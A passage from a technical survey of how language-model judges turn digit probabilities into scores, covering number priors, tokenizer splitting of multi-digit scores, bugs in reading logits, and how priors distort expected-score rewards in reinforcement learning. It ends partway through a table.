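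Sato and colleagues nevertheless recommend using kurtosis to choose a judge when no human scores are available. They found a correlation of -0.60 between kurtosis and agreement with people in both translation and grammar scoring. Leaving out the most extreme case, Gemma's English–German result, changes the translation correlation only to -0.58. In all ten translation and grammar datasets, the two aligned judges with the lowest kurtosis also agreed best with people.

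This is better support than the single coefficient, but it comes from only four models. The results on the word-difficulty task also weaken it, because the pattern held in six of the nine languages there and reversed in Catalan and Sinhala.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. A strong number prior can hide real differences between texts. But a judge that can't tell good translations from bad ones has little evidence to outweigh its prior, so it will default to the number its prior makes most likely. High kurtosis would then be a result of poor judgement, and removing the clustering would not make the judge more accurate.

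Sato and colleagues also report a weaker bias in low-resource languages, for which little training text exists. In translation from Nepali and Sinhala, the aligned models did not concentrate heavily on one score. The researchers suggest that this is because these languages are rarer in the alignment data, but the models' developers have not fully disclosed that data. The word-difficulty results show the opposite pattern, with kurtosis rising for all four models in Sinhala, reaching 18.41 for Llama, and falling for three of the four in English. Differences between the datasets may explain the translation result just as well as differences in training.

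### Base and aligned models at randomness

Random-number tests separate the effect of alignment training from the quality of the texts being scored. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 base models and four aligned versions of each for a random integer from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 valid answers per model. The base models already answered 7 most often, but the aligned versions preferred it more strongly, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution. Meta's aligned version answered 7 most of the time.

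The 70-billion-parameter models' numbers were further from uniform than those of the 8-billion-parameter models. Raising the temperature of the aligned 8-billion-parameter models made their next-token distributions at least as spread out as the base model's, but their numbers were still less uniform because much of the extra probability went to invalid answers.

The loss of randomness matters in games where a player has to be unpredictable. West and Potts had the models play hide-and-seek against an opponent that could see their probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5% of the rounds, and Meta's aligned version of it won 31%.

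Ansari's calculations extend the comparison to 15 pairs of base and aligned models with up to 8 billion parameters. For numbers from 1 to 30, the measure was total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform:

$$TV=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{30}\left|P(n)-\frac{1}{30}\right|$$

The distance grew in all 15 pairs. For Gemma-3-4B it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum possible, and the aligned model put nearly all of its probability on 17. But the models didn't converge on one number. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, and a base model's most likely number didn't predict its aligned version's. The base models were given two worked examples and the aligned models were given a chat prompt, so the format may account for some of the change.

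Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to draw from five stated distributions, such as a fair coin or a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and measured the total variation distance between the 200 answers and the target. They kept the prompt the same and added different amounts of the weight difference between a base model and its aligned version to the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference.

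More training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained on trillions more tokens without instructions, came slightly closer to the targets than its base model.

Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a version from every stage of training:

| OLMo-2 version | Average distance from target |
|---|---:|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
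| After preference tuning | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

Each training stage moved the answers further from the target. Because each stage builds on the one before, the table can't show the effect of preference tuning or reinforcement learning alone. Supervised fine-tuning can be enough to increase the distance, since it also rose for Mistral-7B, whose developers describe no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Scoring the same human-rated texts with each OLMo-2 version would show whether a judge's preference for certain numbers also grows with each stage.

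Alignment training evidently concentrates probability on fewer answers, but which answers those are depends on the request. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Ansari's aligned models almost never chose a multiple of ten, while their base versions did so about as often as expected by chance. On long scales, however, judge models and models stating their confidence favour round numbers. The favourite score of about 8 in Sato and colleagues' tests therefore needs a separate explanation. For example, training that rewards agreeable answers might make judges lenient, but their experiments can't distinguish leniency from a preference for the digit.

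A single neuron can strongly influence which number a model chooses. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, silenced one late feed-forward neuron in Qwen3-4B, an aligned model, and asked for a number from 1 to 40. With wordings they had not used to select the neuron, the share of 17s rose from 2% to 77%. Silencing any of 100 randomly chosen neurons raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.3 percentage points. The neuron's location fits Shao and colleagues' findings, although Huang and Liu searched only the last quarter of the layers. They do not explain how training gave the neuron this role.

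## How tokenizers split scores into pieces

On a scale from 1 to 5, the probability of the token "1" is the probability of the score 1, as long as the judge writes whole numbers. On a scale from 1 to 10, this is often false, because "1" can also be the first token of "10". Whether "10" is split this way depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. A researcher who overlooks the split can mistake a judge that tends to give 10s for one that tends to give 1s.

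### Single digits and groups of digits

Some tokenizers make every digit a token of its own, while others have a separate token for each number of up to three digits. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, counted the tokens that several models use on either side of 10:

| Model | Tokens for a one-digit number | Tokens for a two-digit number |
|---|---:|---:|
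| Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 1 |

The extra token for Mistral and Phi stands for a leading space, so these two models also split numbers digit by digit. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from left to right, as *IGC* (2025) describes, so a score of 100 is one token and 1000 becomes "100" and "0".

Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 both have multi-digit tokens, so Shao and colleagues left them out of their analysis of first wrong digits. Their finding that these digits roughly follow Benford's law therefore comes only from models that write one digit at a time.

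Models in the same family can split numbers differently. Llama 2 and Phi-3.5-mini make each digit a separate token, while Llama 3 and Phi-4 group digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), recent open GPT models also have tokens for all numbers of one to three digits. The only safe way to check how a judge splits scores is to run every permitted score through its own tokenizer.

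The tokenizer may also affect when a model settles on a number. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examined the internal states of models about to write the three-digit result of an addition. In Llama-3, which writes the whole result as one token, a simple classifier could identify all three digits. In Gemma and Mistral, it could identify the first digit well but got the last one right less than 24% of the time. If scoring works like addition, a Mistral judge that writes 85 may choose the 8 before it has settled on the 5. The number prior could then influence the choice of each digit separately.

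Dai and Wang measured token probabilities for multiples of five in two models. One of them, Qwen3, mostly writes one digit per token, so a first digit of 9 could begin either 95 or 93. The probability reported for Qwen3 must therefore describe the second digit or some combination of the two.

### When 1 and 10 share a first token

Suppose a Qwen2.5 judge scores a text from 1 to 10, with invented probabilities. For the first token of the score, it gives "8" a probability of 0.40, "1" 0.30, "7" 0.20 and "9" 0.10. After a "1", the next token is "0" with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise the number ends. The score 10 has a probability of $0.30\times 0.8=0.24$, and the score 1 has a probability of $0.30\times 0.2=0.06$.

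| Score | Correct probability | With all of "1" credited to the score 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| **Expected score** | **7.96** | **5.80** |

The mistake lowers the expected score by 2.16 points. The reduction is always nine times the probability of a 10, so it is largest for the best texts. A text with $P(10)=0.9$ and $P(9)=0.1$ should have an expected score of 9.9, but the faulty calculation gives it 1.8, which is lower than the score of almost any mediocre text.

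The fault is easy to check for. The expected scores never come near 10, and texts that people rate highly get very low expected scores, even though the judge often writes 10 for the same texts.

Asato and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B tended to choose 1 as a random number. This can't be an artefact of 1 and 10 sharing a first token, because none of the study's score ranges went up to 10. Wang and colleagues' range of 1 to 9 and Sato and colleagues' range of 0 to 9 also avoid this problem. The overlap is much larger on a scale from 0 to 100, because with a digit-splitting tokenizer, "1" begins the scores 1, 10 to 19, and 100.

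Splitting can also make greedy decoding output a score other than the mode, which doesn't happen when every score is one token. Suppose 8 has a probability of 0.40, 10 has 0.22 and 1 has 0.20. The mode is 8, but the first token "1" has a total probability of 0.42 because both 1 and 10 start with it. Greedy decoding therefore writes "1" and then "0", giving a score of 10, which is only about half as probable as 8.

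### Recovering the probability of a whole score

The chain rule of probability gives the correct values. For a two-digit score with the digits $A$ and $B$, it multiplies the probability of the first digit by the probability of the second digit given the first:

$$P(AB)=P(A)\;P(B\mid A)$$

A one-digit score needs a similar product with the probability that the number ends there:

$$P(A)_{\text{score}}=P(A)\;P(\text{end}\mid A)$$

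Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, used this method to study games in which a model picks a whole number from 0 to 30. They counted a "2" token as the number 2 only if the next token ended the output. Otherwise, the probability of 2 would have included the probabilities of 20 through 29. They also worked out from the tokens in each response whether the tokenizer splits digits, instead of relying on a list of models.

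Their prompts asked for only the number, so a complete answer ended with it. But judge models often write "8/10" or start a new line after the score, so any token that can't continue the number should count as its end. On scales up to 100, this check must also come after two-digit scores, or 100 will be counted as 10.

A single response doesn't supply all the probabilities needed to apply the chain rule. If a judge writes 23, the probabilities at the second position show how likely 20 or 25 would have been, but not what would have followed a "1". To find out, the researcher has to put the "1" into the output and run the model again from there. This is simple with an open-weight model, but some commercial interfaces don't allow it.

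#### The token tree

*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) handles all the branches at once. Its method makes an ordinary language model choose from a numbered list of options, but works equally well for scores. The output starts with fixed text that ends in an opening bracket, and each possible answer is a number followed by a closing bracket, such as "1]" or "10]". The closing bracket replaces the end-of-number check, because "1]" can't be the beginning of "10]".

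The possible answers form a tree. With a tokenizer that splits digits, "1]" and "10]" share the branch "1" and then separate into "]" and "0". With one that groups digits, they separate at the first token. The model processes the prompt once and then needs at most one to three short further steps, even for more than 150 options. The method adds up the log-probabilities (natural logarithms of the probabilities) along each branch and rescales the results:

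$$s_k=\sum_{t=1}^{n_k}\log p(c_{k,t}\mid x,c_{k,<t}),\qquad P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $c_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token of answer $k$, $n_k$ is the number of tokens in that answer, and $x$ is the prompt with the fixed text.

For training, Li and Wagle use a second formula that rescales at every branching point instead of once at the end:

$$q(k\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n_k}\frac{p(c_{k,t}\mid x,c_{k,<t})}{m(c_{k,<t})}$$

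The denominator $m$ is the total probability of the tokens permitted at that point. The two formulas agree only if the model gives little probability to other tokens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first token is "1" with a probability of 0.30 and "8" with a probability of 0.70. After "8", the closing bracket has a probability of 0.95. After "1", the bracket and "0" together have a probability of only 0.50. Rescaling once at the end gives the scores 1 and 10 a combined probability of 18%, while rescaling at every step gives them 30%.

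When software forces a judge to write a valid score by blocking all other tokens, it samples from the second distribution. The forced score can therefore differ from the expected score given by the first formula, even when both are calculated correctly.

Averaging the log-probabilities of a score's tokens is a common way to compare answers of different lengths, but it gives neither distribution. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this to reduce the effect of answer length when testing how models compare measurements. That may be reasonable for ranking long answers, but it inflates two-digit scores. In the first example above, "1" and "0" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.8, whose geometric mean is 0.49. Averaging would therefore rank 10 above 8, even though 8 has a probability of 0.40 and 10 has a probability of only 0.24.

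#### The option-10 effect

Correct arithmetic recovers what the model would write, but the shared token may also change the model's choice. Li and Wagle found signs of this when they fine-tuned two Qwen models, which split numbers into digits, to choose from numbered lists. Their test questions included 658 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions.

Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model picked option 10 on 45 of these questions. Afterwards it picked option 10 on 24 to 32 of them, depending on how strongly the training penalised departures from the original model. Surprisingly, the largest fall came with the strongest penalty. In that case, picks of option 1 rose from 123 to 147, nearly matching the fall in picks of option 10, and the model answered 15 fewer of these questions correctly. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, picks of option 10 fell from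 18 to as few as 2.

The lost answers went to option 1, which suggests that the token that 1 and 10 share caused the shift. If the model had only become less willing to choose the last option, those answers should have spread over the other nine. But option 1 is also first in the list, and the 4-billion-parameter model picked it on 19% of the questions before any fine-tuning, so a preference for the first position could contribute. Li and Wagle leave the cause open and suggest repeating the test with a tokenizer that groups digits, where 1 and 10 have no token in common.

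These were option numbers, not ratings, but a fine-tuned judge that scores from 1 to 10 also has to either stop after "1" or add a "0". A scale from 0 to 9 would avoid this.

### Decimals

Decimals create the same problem with any tokenizer. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3.8, which becomes the three tokens "3", "." and "8". The probability of the first token covers 3 and every decimal from 3.1 to 3.9. Suppose a judge gives equal probability to 3.8 and 4.1. The expected score is 3.95, but an average over the first tokens is 3.5, because it drops everything after the decimal point.

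Ji and colleagues note that a tokenizer may split 3.85 into "3", "." and "85", or into "3", ".", "8" and "5". Qwen3 mostly writes the digits after the point one by one, whereas OLMo 3 groups them. When the digits are separate, 3.8 and 3.85 begin with the same three tokens, so a researcher again has to check whether the number ends after the 8. The strings "4", "4.0" and "4.00" all express the same score, so their probabilities should be added together. Counting only one of them understates the probability of a score of 4.

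Computing all these branches is possible but rarely worthwhile. Ji and colleagues have the judge write only whole numbers from 1 to 5 and obtain decimals from the expected score, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. They also train the model so that this average matches human scores. Restricting the output to whole numbers loses little, since G-Eval's judges tended to return them anyway.

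### Faults in reading the probabilities

Even when every score is a single token, the researcher's program can read the wrong probabilities. Several of the bugs that cause this produce plausible scores and no error message, so each needs its own test.

#### The wrong position

When a judge explains its score first, the explanation may contain other numbers, such as "Step 2" or "5 charts". Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, studied three judges that score answers about images from 1 to 5, and searched for the score in three stages:

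1. The program looks for the text "Score:" and takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. This worked for at least 95% of the outputs of two judges, LLaVA-Critic-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.
2. If that text is missing, the program looks for the word "score" or "rating" with a digit close behind.
3. If this fails too, it searches backwards from the end and takes the last digit from 1 to 5. About 1% of the third judge's outputs needed this.

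The researchers checked 100 outputs per judge by hand and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The check barely tests the backward search, since only about one output in a sample of that size would reach that stage. This last stage is the riskiest, because in an output that ends with "4/5" or "4 out of 5", the last digit is the top of the scale rather than the score. An excess of top scores among outputs without the requested format would be a warning sign of this error.

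A program that finds the score by counting tokens can also pick the wrong token if the text before the score changes. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) shows the answer "Score: 3*" split into five tokens: "Score", a colon, a space, "3", and an asterisk with two line breaks. The digit is the fourth token, but its position changes if the model leaves out the colon.

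Another common mistake is to read the logits one position too late, at the score itself. A language model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the logits there are for the comma or line break that follows the score. The logits for the score come from the position before it. Ji and colleagues find the score's character in the text, convert that to a token position, and read the logits one position earlier.

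Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, avoids the search. Six Qwen2.5 judges score summaries without writing anything, and the program reads the probabilities of "1" to "5" directly after the prompt. Narayanan puts padding, the filler tokens that make all prompts in a batch equally long, on the left so that the last position is always the true end of the prompt. With padding on the right, the last position could be a filler token. The program also cuts prompts that are too long from the left, which removes the start of the article and keeps the rubric.

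A good test for all of these errors is to compare the most probable score at the chosen position with the number the judge writes under greedy decoding. For single-token scores, the two should always match.

#### Spaces before the digit

Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "4" and "4" with a leading space. If the judge uses one and the program looks up the other, the permitted scores seem to have almost no probability, even though the judge writes valid numbers. Kumar and colleagues remove leading spaces and similar markers before matching. The program must still add up the probabilities of the matching tokens, as *Auditing the Judge* does, because storing them under the same label lets one value overwrite the other.

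SentencePiece, the tokenizer software behind Llama 2, treats the start of any text as the start of a word, so a score tokenized on its own gains an extra token that it doesn't have in the middle of an output. A program that looks up "1" to "5" separately and keeps only the first token of each may get the same word-start token five times. All five scores then have the same probability, and every text gets an expected score of 3.

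Li and Wagle prevent this by tokenizing the prompt and answer together, then checking that the result begins with exactly the tokens the prompt produces on its own. The check also catches cases where the end of the prompt merges with the start of the answer.

#### Missing tokens

When an interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, they usually cover a scale from 1 to 5, but they can't cover all 101 scores from 0 to 100. Some researchers work with only the top five tokens. Some of the returned tokens may also be words or punctuation. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) reports that an attempt to average the five most probable tokens failed because some of them were not numbers.

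The formula in that study also multiplies each number by its probability without rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. If the listed numbers average 90 but their probabilities sum to only 0.9, the result is 81. Expected scores below every plausible score, or even below the lowest permitted one, are a sign of this mistake.

Researchers have handled missing labels differently, and the choice can change the ranking. *ReGround* (2026) asks a model whether a passage is relevant, with A for yes and B for no, and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. If only one label is in the list, it uses that label's original probability. Suppose A has a probability of 0.85 for two passages, and B has 0.05 for the first but is missing for the second. The first passage gets $0.85/0.90=0.94$ and the second only 0.85, although the model gave B a lower probability for the second. *MoVa* (2025), which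 labels texts by the moral values they express, gives the remaining label a probability of 1. That ranks the passages correctly in this example but makes the model look completely certain.

Montero-Porras and colleagues add up the probabilities of the valid answers among the five tokens returned, without filling in the missing ones. They exclude any case with a total below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution. If the total is $c$, the missing probability can change the expected score by at most $(1-c)$ times the width of the scale. At the 0.90 threshold, that is 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 10. However, the excluded cases tend to be those in which the model was least certain, so a judge will look more decisive in the remaining data than it really is.

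#### The floor value

Another solution is to give every missing token the same small probability, called a floor. For Gemini, which returned 20 tokens, Kumar and colleagues used a log-probability of -11.5, or about 1 in 100,000. Fewer than 0.5% of the outputs needed it. Changing the floor to -9 or -15 had no measurable effect on the ranges of plausible human scores they computed from the five log-probabilities.

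An expected score is even less sensitive to the floor. If a judge gives a 5 and the other four scores are missing, a floor of -11.5 lowers the expected score by about 0.0001 points, and a floor of -9 lowers it by about 0.001. Methods that compare log-probabilities directly are more sensitive, since the same change in the floor moves a missing score's log-probability by 2.5 relative to the others.

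The floor can also be too high. Gemini gave its top score a probability above 99.9% in 77% of cases. When one token has nearly all the probability, other tokens in the list can have log-probabilities far below -11.5. In the ChatGPT answer "Score: 3*", the fifth most probable token had a log-probability of -21 at the colon and about -17 just after the digit. If a judge's list contains "2" at -13 and lacks "1", a floor of -11.5 makes 1 more probable than 2, although it must be less probable. The lowest value in the list is a better upper limit for a missing token. Repeating the analysis with several floors shows whether the choice affects the results.

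A calculation can also fail to return a number. Kumar and colleagues found this in fewer than 0.1% of outputs, where the judge had got stuck repeating itself. They set these values to -100 and flagged the outputs. Excluding those outputs did not change the results.

#### Little probability on the permitted scores

Researchers can detect when a judge was about to write something other than a score by recording the total probability of the permitted scores before rescaling. Narayanan did this for every judgement and found that the total never fell below 0.9997, so rescaling changed almost nothing. The prompts asked twice for a single digit, which probably helped.

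Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, account for refusals when calculating scores. Their judges score responses from 0 to 100 or output a special refusal token. They set a response aside if the combined probability of all valid numbers and the refusal token is below 0.25. Otherwise, they record a refusal if the refusal token is more probable than all the numbers combined, and an expected score if not. The threshold is lenient, since a response with 0.20 on numbers and 0.10 on refusal still gets a normal-looking score based on a fifth of the judge's probability.

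They read the score from the first output token alone. This works for Llama-3.1-70B, one of their two judges, because its vocabulary has a token for every number from 0 to 100. With a Qwen judge, the same program would read only the first digit, so an 85 would count as an 8.

A high total probability doesn't rule out such errors. The digits can hold nearly all of the probability at "Step 2" too, and on a scale from 1 to 10, the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "9" can add up to 1 even though every 10 is counted as a 1. Narayanan's program therefore also checks that each permitted score is a single token, and stops with an error if one is not.

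## How a number prior distorts rewards read from digit probabilities

A program can read every probability correctly and still produce a distorted score, because the probabilities include the number prior. In an evaluation, this affects only the reported score. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, gets a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that earned more, so errors in the reward also affect what it learns.

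### Expected scores as rewards

In an early example from Google, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) replaced human preference labels with a language model's. In their standard method, a judge model compares pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict its choices. They also tested a shortcut, direct RLAIF, in which the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the expected score rescaled to between -1 and 1, so an expected score of 8 becomes a reward of 0.56.

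People preferred summaries from the model trained this way to those from the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% when training used a reward model built from the same judge's comparisons. We can't credit the difference to the expected score alone, because the shortcut also replaced comparisons with ratings and removed the reward model. A reward model becomes less accurate as the trained model's responses drift away from those the reward model learned from.

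More recently, *UniWorld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used expected scores to train image editors. A vision-language model is given the original image, the edited image and the instruction, and rates the edit from 0 to 5 without an explanation. The reward is the expected score divided by 5. Training raised the editor FLUX.1-Kontext from 3.71 to 4.02 on the ImgEdit benchmark, and people preferred its images to those it produced before this training. Ji and colleagues also intend their expected score for formal mathematics to be used as a reward.

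A yes/no verdict is a scale with two points, and its expected score is the probability of "yes". In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on exam questions while a second model checked its answers against a reference. They compared a binary reward, the checker's verdict, with a soft reward, the probability behind the verdict. On mathematics, accuracy under the two rewards differed by at most 0.8 points in all six comparisons. On questions from many subjects, the soft reward gave higher accuracy in four comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points, and lower accuracy in two, by 0.1 and 1.5 points.

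These results are little evidence about token priors, because both rewards contain the same prior. If the checker samples its verdict at temperature 1, the binary reward equals the soft reward plus noise that averages to zero.

### The case for the expected score

The strongest evidence for expected scores remains the comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which they usually beat mode scores. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9:

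| Judge model | Mode, with explanation | Mode, without | Expected, with explanation | Expected, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Most of the expected score's advantage over the mode comes from its fractional part. When Wang and colleagues rounded the expected score to a whole number, GPT-4o's accuracy without explanations fell from 88.0% to 85.2% and Llama's from 79.3% to 75.0%, though both were still more accurate than with the mode. Subtracting a measure of how far the distribution extends below its average from the expected score gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench for both judges, at 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama.

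In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason by proving that two different score distributions can have the same discrete score but different expected scores. The two texts in the first section that tied on a mode score of 4 are such a pair. The theorem shows only that such pairs exist. Expected scores lose information too, since a judge certain of a 3 and one split evenly between 1 and 5 both give an expected score of 3.

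They also measured how often a judge's scores conflict with its own choices when it compares the same two responses directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, their method lowered this rate from 23.32% to 14.89%. They count a tied score as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner. Whole-number scores often tie, and breaking those ties at random would alone remove about half of these conflicts. The method also moves the judge to a finer scale, for example from 5 points to 100, so probability weighting is not the only change.

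*TrustJudge* describes a softmax over logits, but its printed equation exponentiates probabilities. On a 100-point scale, the equation as printed would give a weight of only 2.7% to a score the judge is certain of, so the formula is worth checking before implementing the method.

#### Why written reasoning reduces the benefit

An explanation narrows the score distribution, as described in the first section, which brings the expected score closer to the mode. Across the four judges in the table, removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for expected scores but only 1.4 points for mode scores.

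The image-editing judge behaved similarly. In *UniWorld-V2*, its expected score agreed with people about which of two edits was better 74.7% of the time without reasoning and 63.4% with it. When the score was taken from the judge's written output, reasoning raised agreement slightly, from 60.8% to 62.4%. The researchers suspect that reasoning makes the judge rely more on its own description of the images and less on the images themselves.

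This comparison may be small. Every reported accuracy is a whole number divided by 194, which suggests 194 pairs if each pair counted once. The prompts also used different scales, 1 to 5 for the written scores without reasoning and 0 to 5 for the expected scores.

Reasoning is more useful when a judge compares two responses directly. In Lee and colleagues' tests with a short prompt, it raised agreement with human preferences by 1.2 to 1.4 points on all three tasks. Wang and colleagues' smaller judges also depended on reasoning to name the better response.

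All of this evidence concerns which of two responses gets the higher score. It doesn't show whether the size of the difference is right, and a number prior distorts the size more than the order.

### Deriving the distortion

Let $e(y)$ be the probability that the evidence alone would give score $y$. A number prior adds a bias $b(y)$ to the logit of each score, multiplied by a strength $s$. The resulting distribution and expected score are

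$$p_s(y)=\frac{e(y)\,e^{s\,b(y)}}{\sum_k e(k)\,e^{s\,b(k)}},\qquad E_s=\sum_y y\,p_s(y)$$

Asato and colleagues use the same form for their correction, which adds a term to each logit to cancel the prior. Differentiating the probability of one score with respect to $s$ gives

$$\frac{dp_s(y)}{ds}=p_s(y)\,\bigl(b(y)-\bar b_s\bigr)$$

where $\bar b_s$ is the average bias, weighted by the current probabilities. A score gains probability if its bias is above this average and loses it otherwise. Multiplying by $y$ and adding up over all scores gives the change in the expected score:

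$$\frac{dE_s}{ds}=\sum_y y\,p_s(y)\,\bigl(b(y)-\bar b_s\bigr)=\mathrm{Cov}_s\bigl(y,b(y)\bigr)$$

The covariance is positive if the prior favours the higher of the scores to which the judge assigns probability, and negative if it favours the lower ones. Scores with no probability do not affect it. For example, if a judge splits all its probability between 2 and 3, a prior that favours 5 over 4 has no effect.

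The covariance can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores times the standard deviation of the bias. If the judge is certain, the scores don't vary, so the prior has no effect. Explanations narrow the distribution, which limits how far a prior can move the score at the last step, but they don't make the score correct.

#### A prior for a single number

The formula becomes simpler if the prior multiplies the weight of one score, $k$, by a factor $r$ and treats the others alike. The expected score then moves from $E$ part of the way towards $k$:

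$$E'=E+w\,(k-E),\qquad w=\frac{(r-1)\,e(k)}{1+(r-1)\,e(k)}$$

A factor of 4, used in the examples below, is a logit difference of about 1.39.

### How the gap between two texts shrinks

A prior that favours the score 4 fourfold has opposite effects on texts on either side of 4. The table shows a good and a middling text on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Text | Evidence | Expected score without prior | With 4 favoured fourfold |
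|---|---|---:|---:|
| Good | 0.2 on 3, 0.3 on 4, 0.5 on 5 | 4.30 | 4.16 |
| Middling | 0.3 on 2, 0.4 on 3, 0.3 on 4 | 3.00 | 3.47 |
| Difference | | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The scoring model gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.3 for both texts, so $w$ is 0.47 for both. Each text's reward moves 47% of the way to 4, so the gap between the two rewards shrinks by 47%.

The prior also gives different scores to texts that deserve the same one. If the judge puts all its probability on 3 for another text, that text's expected score stays at 3.00, almost half a point below the middling text's. The only difference is that the judge spreads its probability more widely for the middling text.

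### When the order reverses

A prior can also put two texts in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence for one text is split evenly between 2 and 5, perhaps because an unusual answer could be either brilliant or beside the point. Its expected score is 3.5, which beats a text that is certainly a 3. If the prior favours 2 over 5 fourfold, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the expected score falls to 2.6, below the other text's 3. Any prior that favours 2 over 5 by more than 2 to 1 reverses the order of this pair.

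The good and middling texts, by contrast, can't change places under any prior that they share. For texts A and B,

$$\frac{p_A(y)}{p_B(y)}=c\,\frac{e_A(y)}{e_B(y)}$$

The prior multiplies the top and bottom of the left-hand fraction by the same amount, so it cancels and leaves a constant $c$ that doesn't depend on the score. Suppose the ratio on the right never falls as the score rises, a condition statisticians call likelihood-ratio order. Then A has less probability than B on the low scores and more on the high ones, so A's expected score can't be lower than B's, either before or after the prior is applied.

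For the good and middling texts, the ratio is 0 at a score of 2, 0.5 at 3, 1 at 4 and infinite at 5, so it rises with the score. For the split text and the certain 3, it is infinite at 2, 0 at 3 and infinite at 5, which makes a reversal possible.

A number prior can rank output A below output B even when A is at least as likely as B to score at or above any given value. Suppose A has a 30% chance of scoring 1 and a 70% chance of scoring 3, while B has a 30% chance of scoring 1 and a 70% chance of scoring 2. A's expected score is 2.40 and B's is 1.70. If the prior gives 3 only a fifth of the weight it gives 1 and 2, A's expected score falls to 1.64, while B's stays at 1.70.

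The guarantee requires the prior to be the same for every text. If fluent writing strengthens the prior, for example, two texts that differ in fluency could swap ranks even if their evidence is in likelihood-ratio order.

### Rankings, thresholds and standardised rewards

#### Pairwise ranking

If a developer only needs to know which of two responses is better, a compressed gap often does no harm, because the expected score is still higher for the good text than for the middling one. A model with a strong number prior can therefore still be highly accurate on a test of pairs, such as RewardBench. The smaller gap matters when the scores have other errors, for instance when a developer estimates the expected score from a few sampled answers, because the same amount of noise then reverses more pairs.

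Label priors also affect direct comparisons. In their standard method, Lee and colleagues have the judge choose between the tokens "1" and "2", ask twice with the responses swapped, and average the results. The swap is meant to reduce position bias, but it also stops a preference for the token "1" from helping either response. If the evidence favours a response 70 to 30 and the prior favours "1" by 4 to 1, the judge gives that response 90% when it is response 1 and 37% when it is response 2. The average of 64% still favours that response, though less strongly than the evidence does.

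#### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold does not provide this protection. If a developer keeps only responses that score at least 4.2, the prior for 4 pulls the good text below the threshold, and it is discarded. The same prior raises middling text enough to pass a threshold of 3.4. A threshold chosen for one judge may therefore be wrong for another that ranks responses equally well.

#### Rewards standardised within a group

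Many developers now train with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In the notation of *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), the standardised reward of response $i$ is

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\xi}$$

Here $r$ contains the rewards of the whole group, and $\xi$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes a response more likely if $\tilde r_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

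If a prior moved every reward by the same amount, or shrank all differences by the same factor, standardising would undo the effect almost completely. But priors usually act unevenly. Suppose a group contains the good text, the middling text and a poor text that the judge is certain is a 2:

| Text | Expected score without prior | Standardised | Expected score with prior | Standardised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
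| Good | 4.30 | 1.27 | 4.16 | 1.05 |
| Middling | 3.00 | -0.11 | 3.47 | 0.29 |
| Poor | 2.00 | -1.17 | 2.00 | -1.34 |

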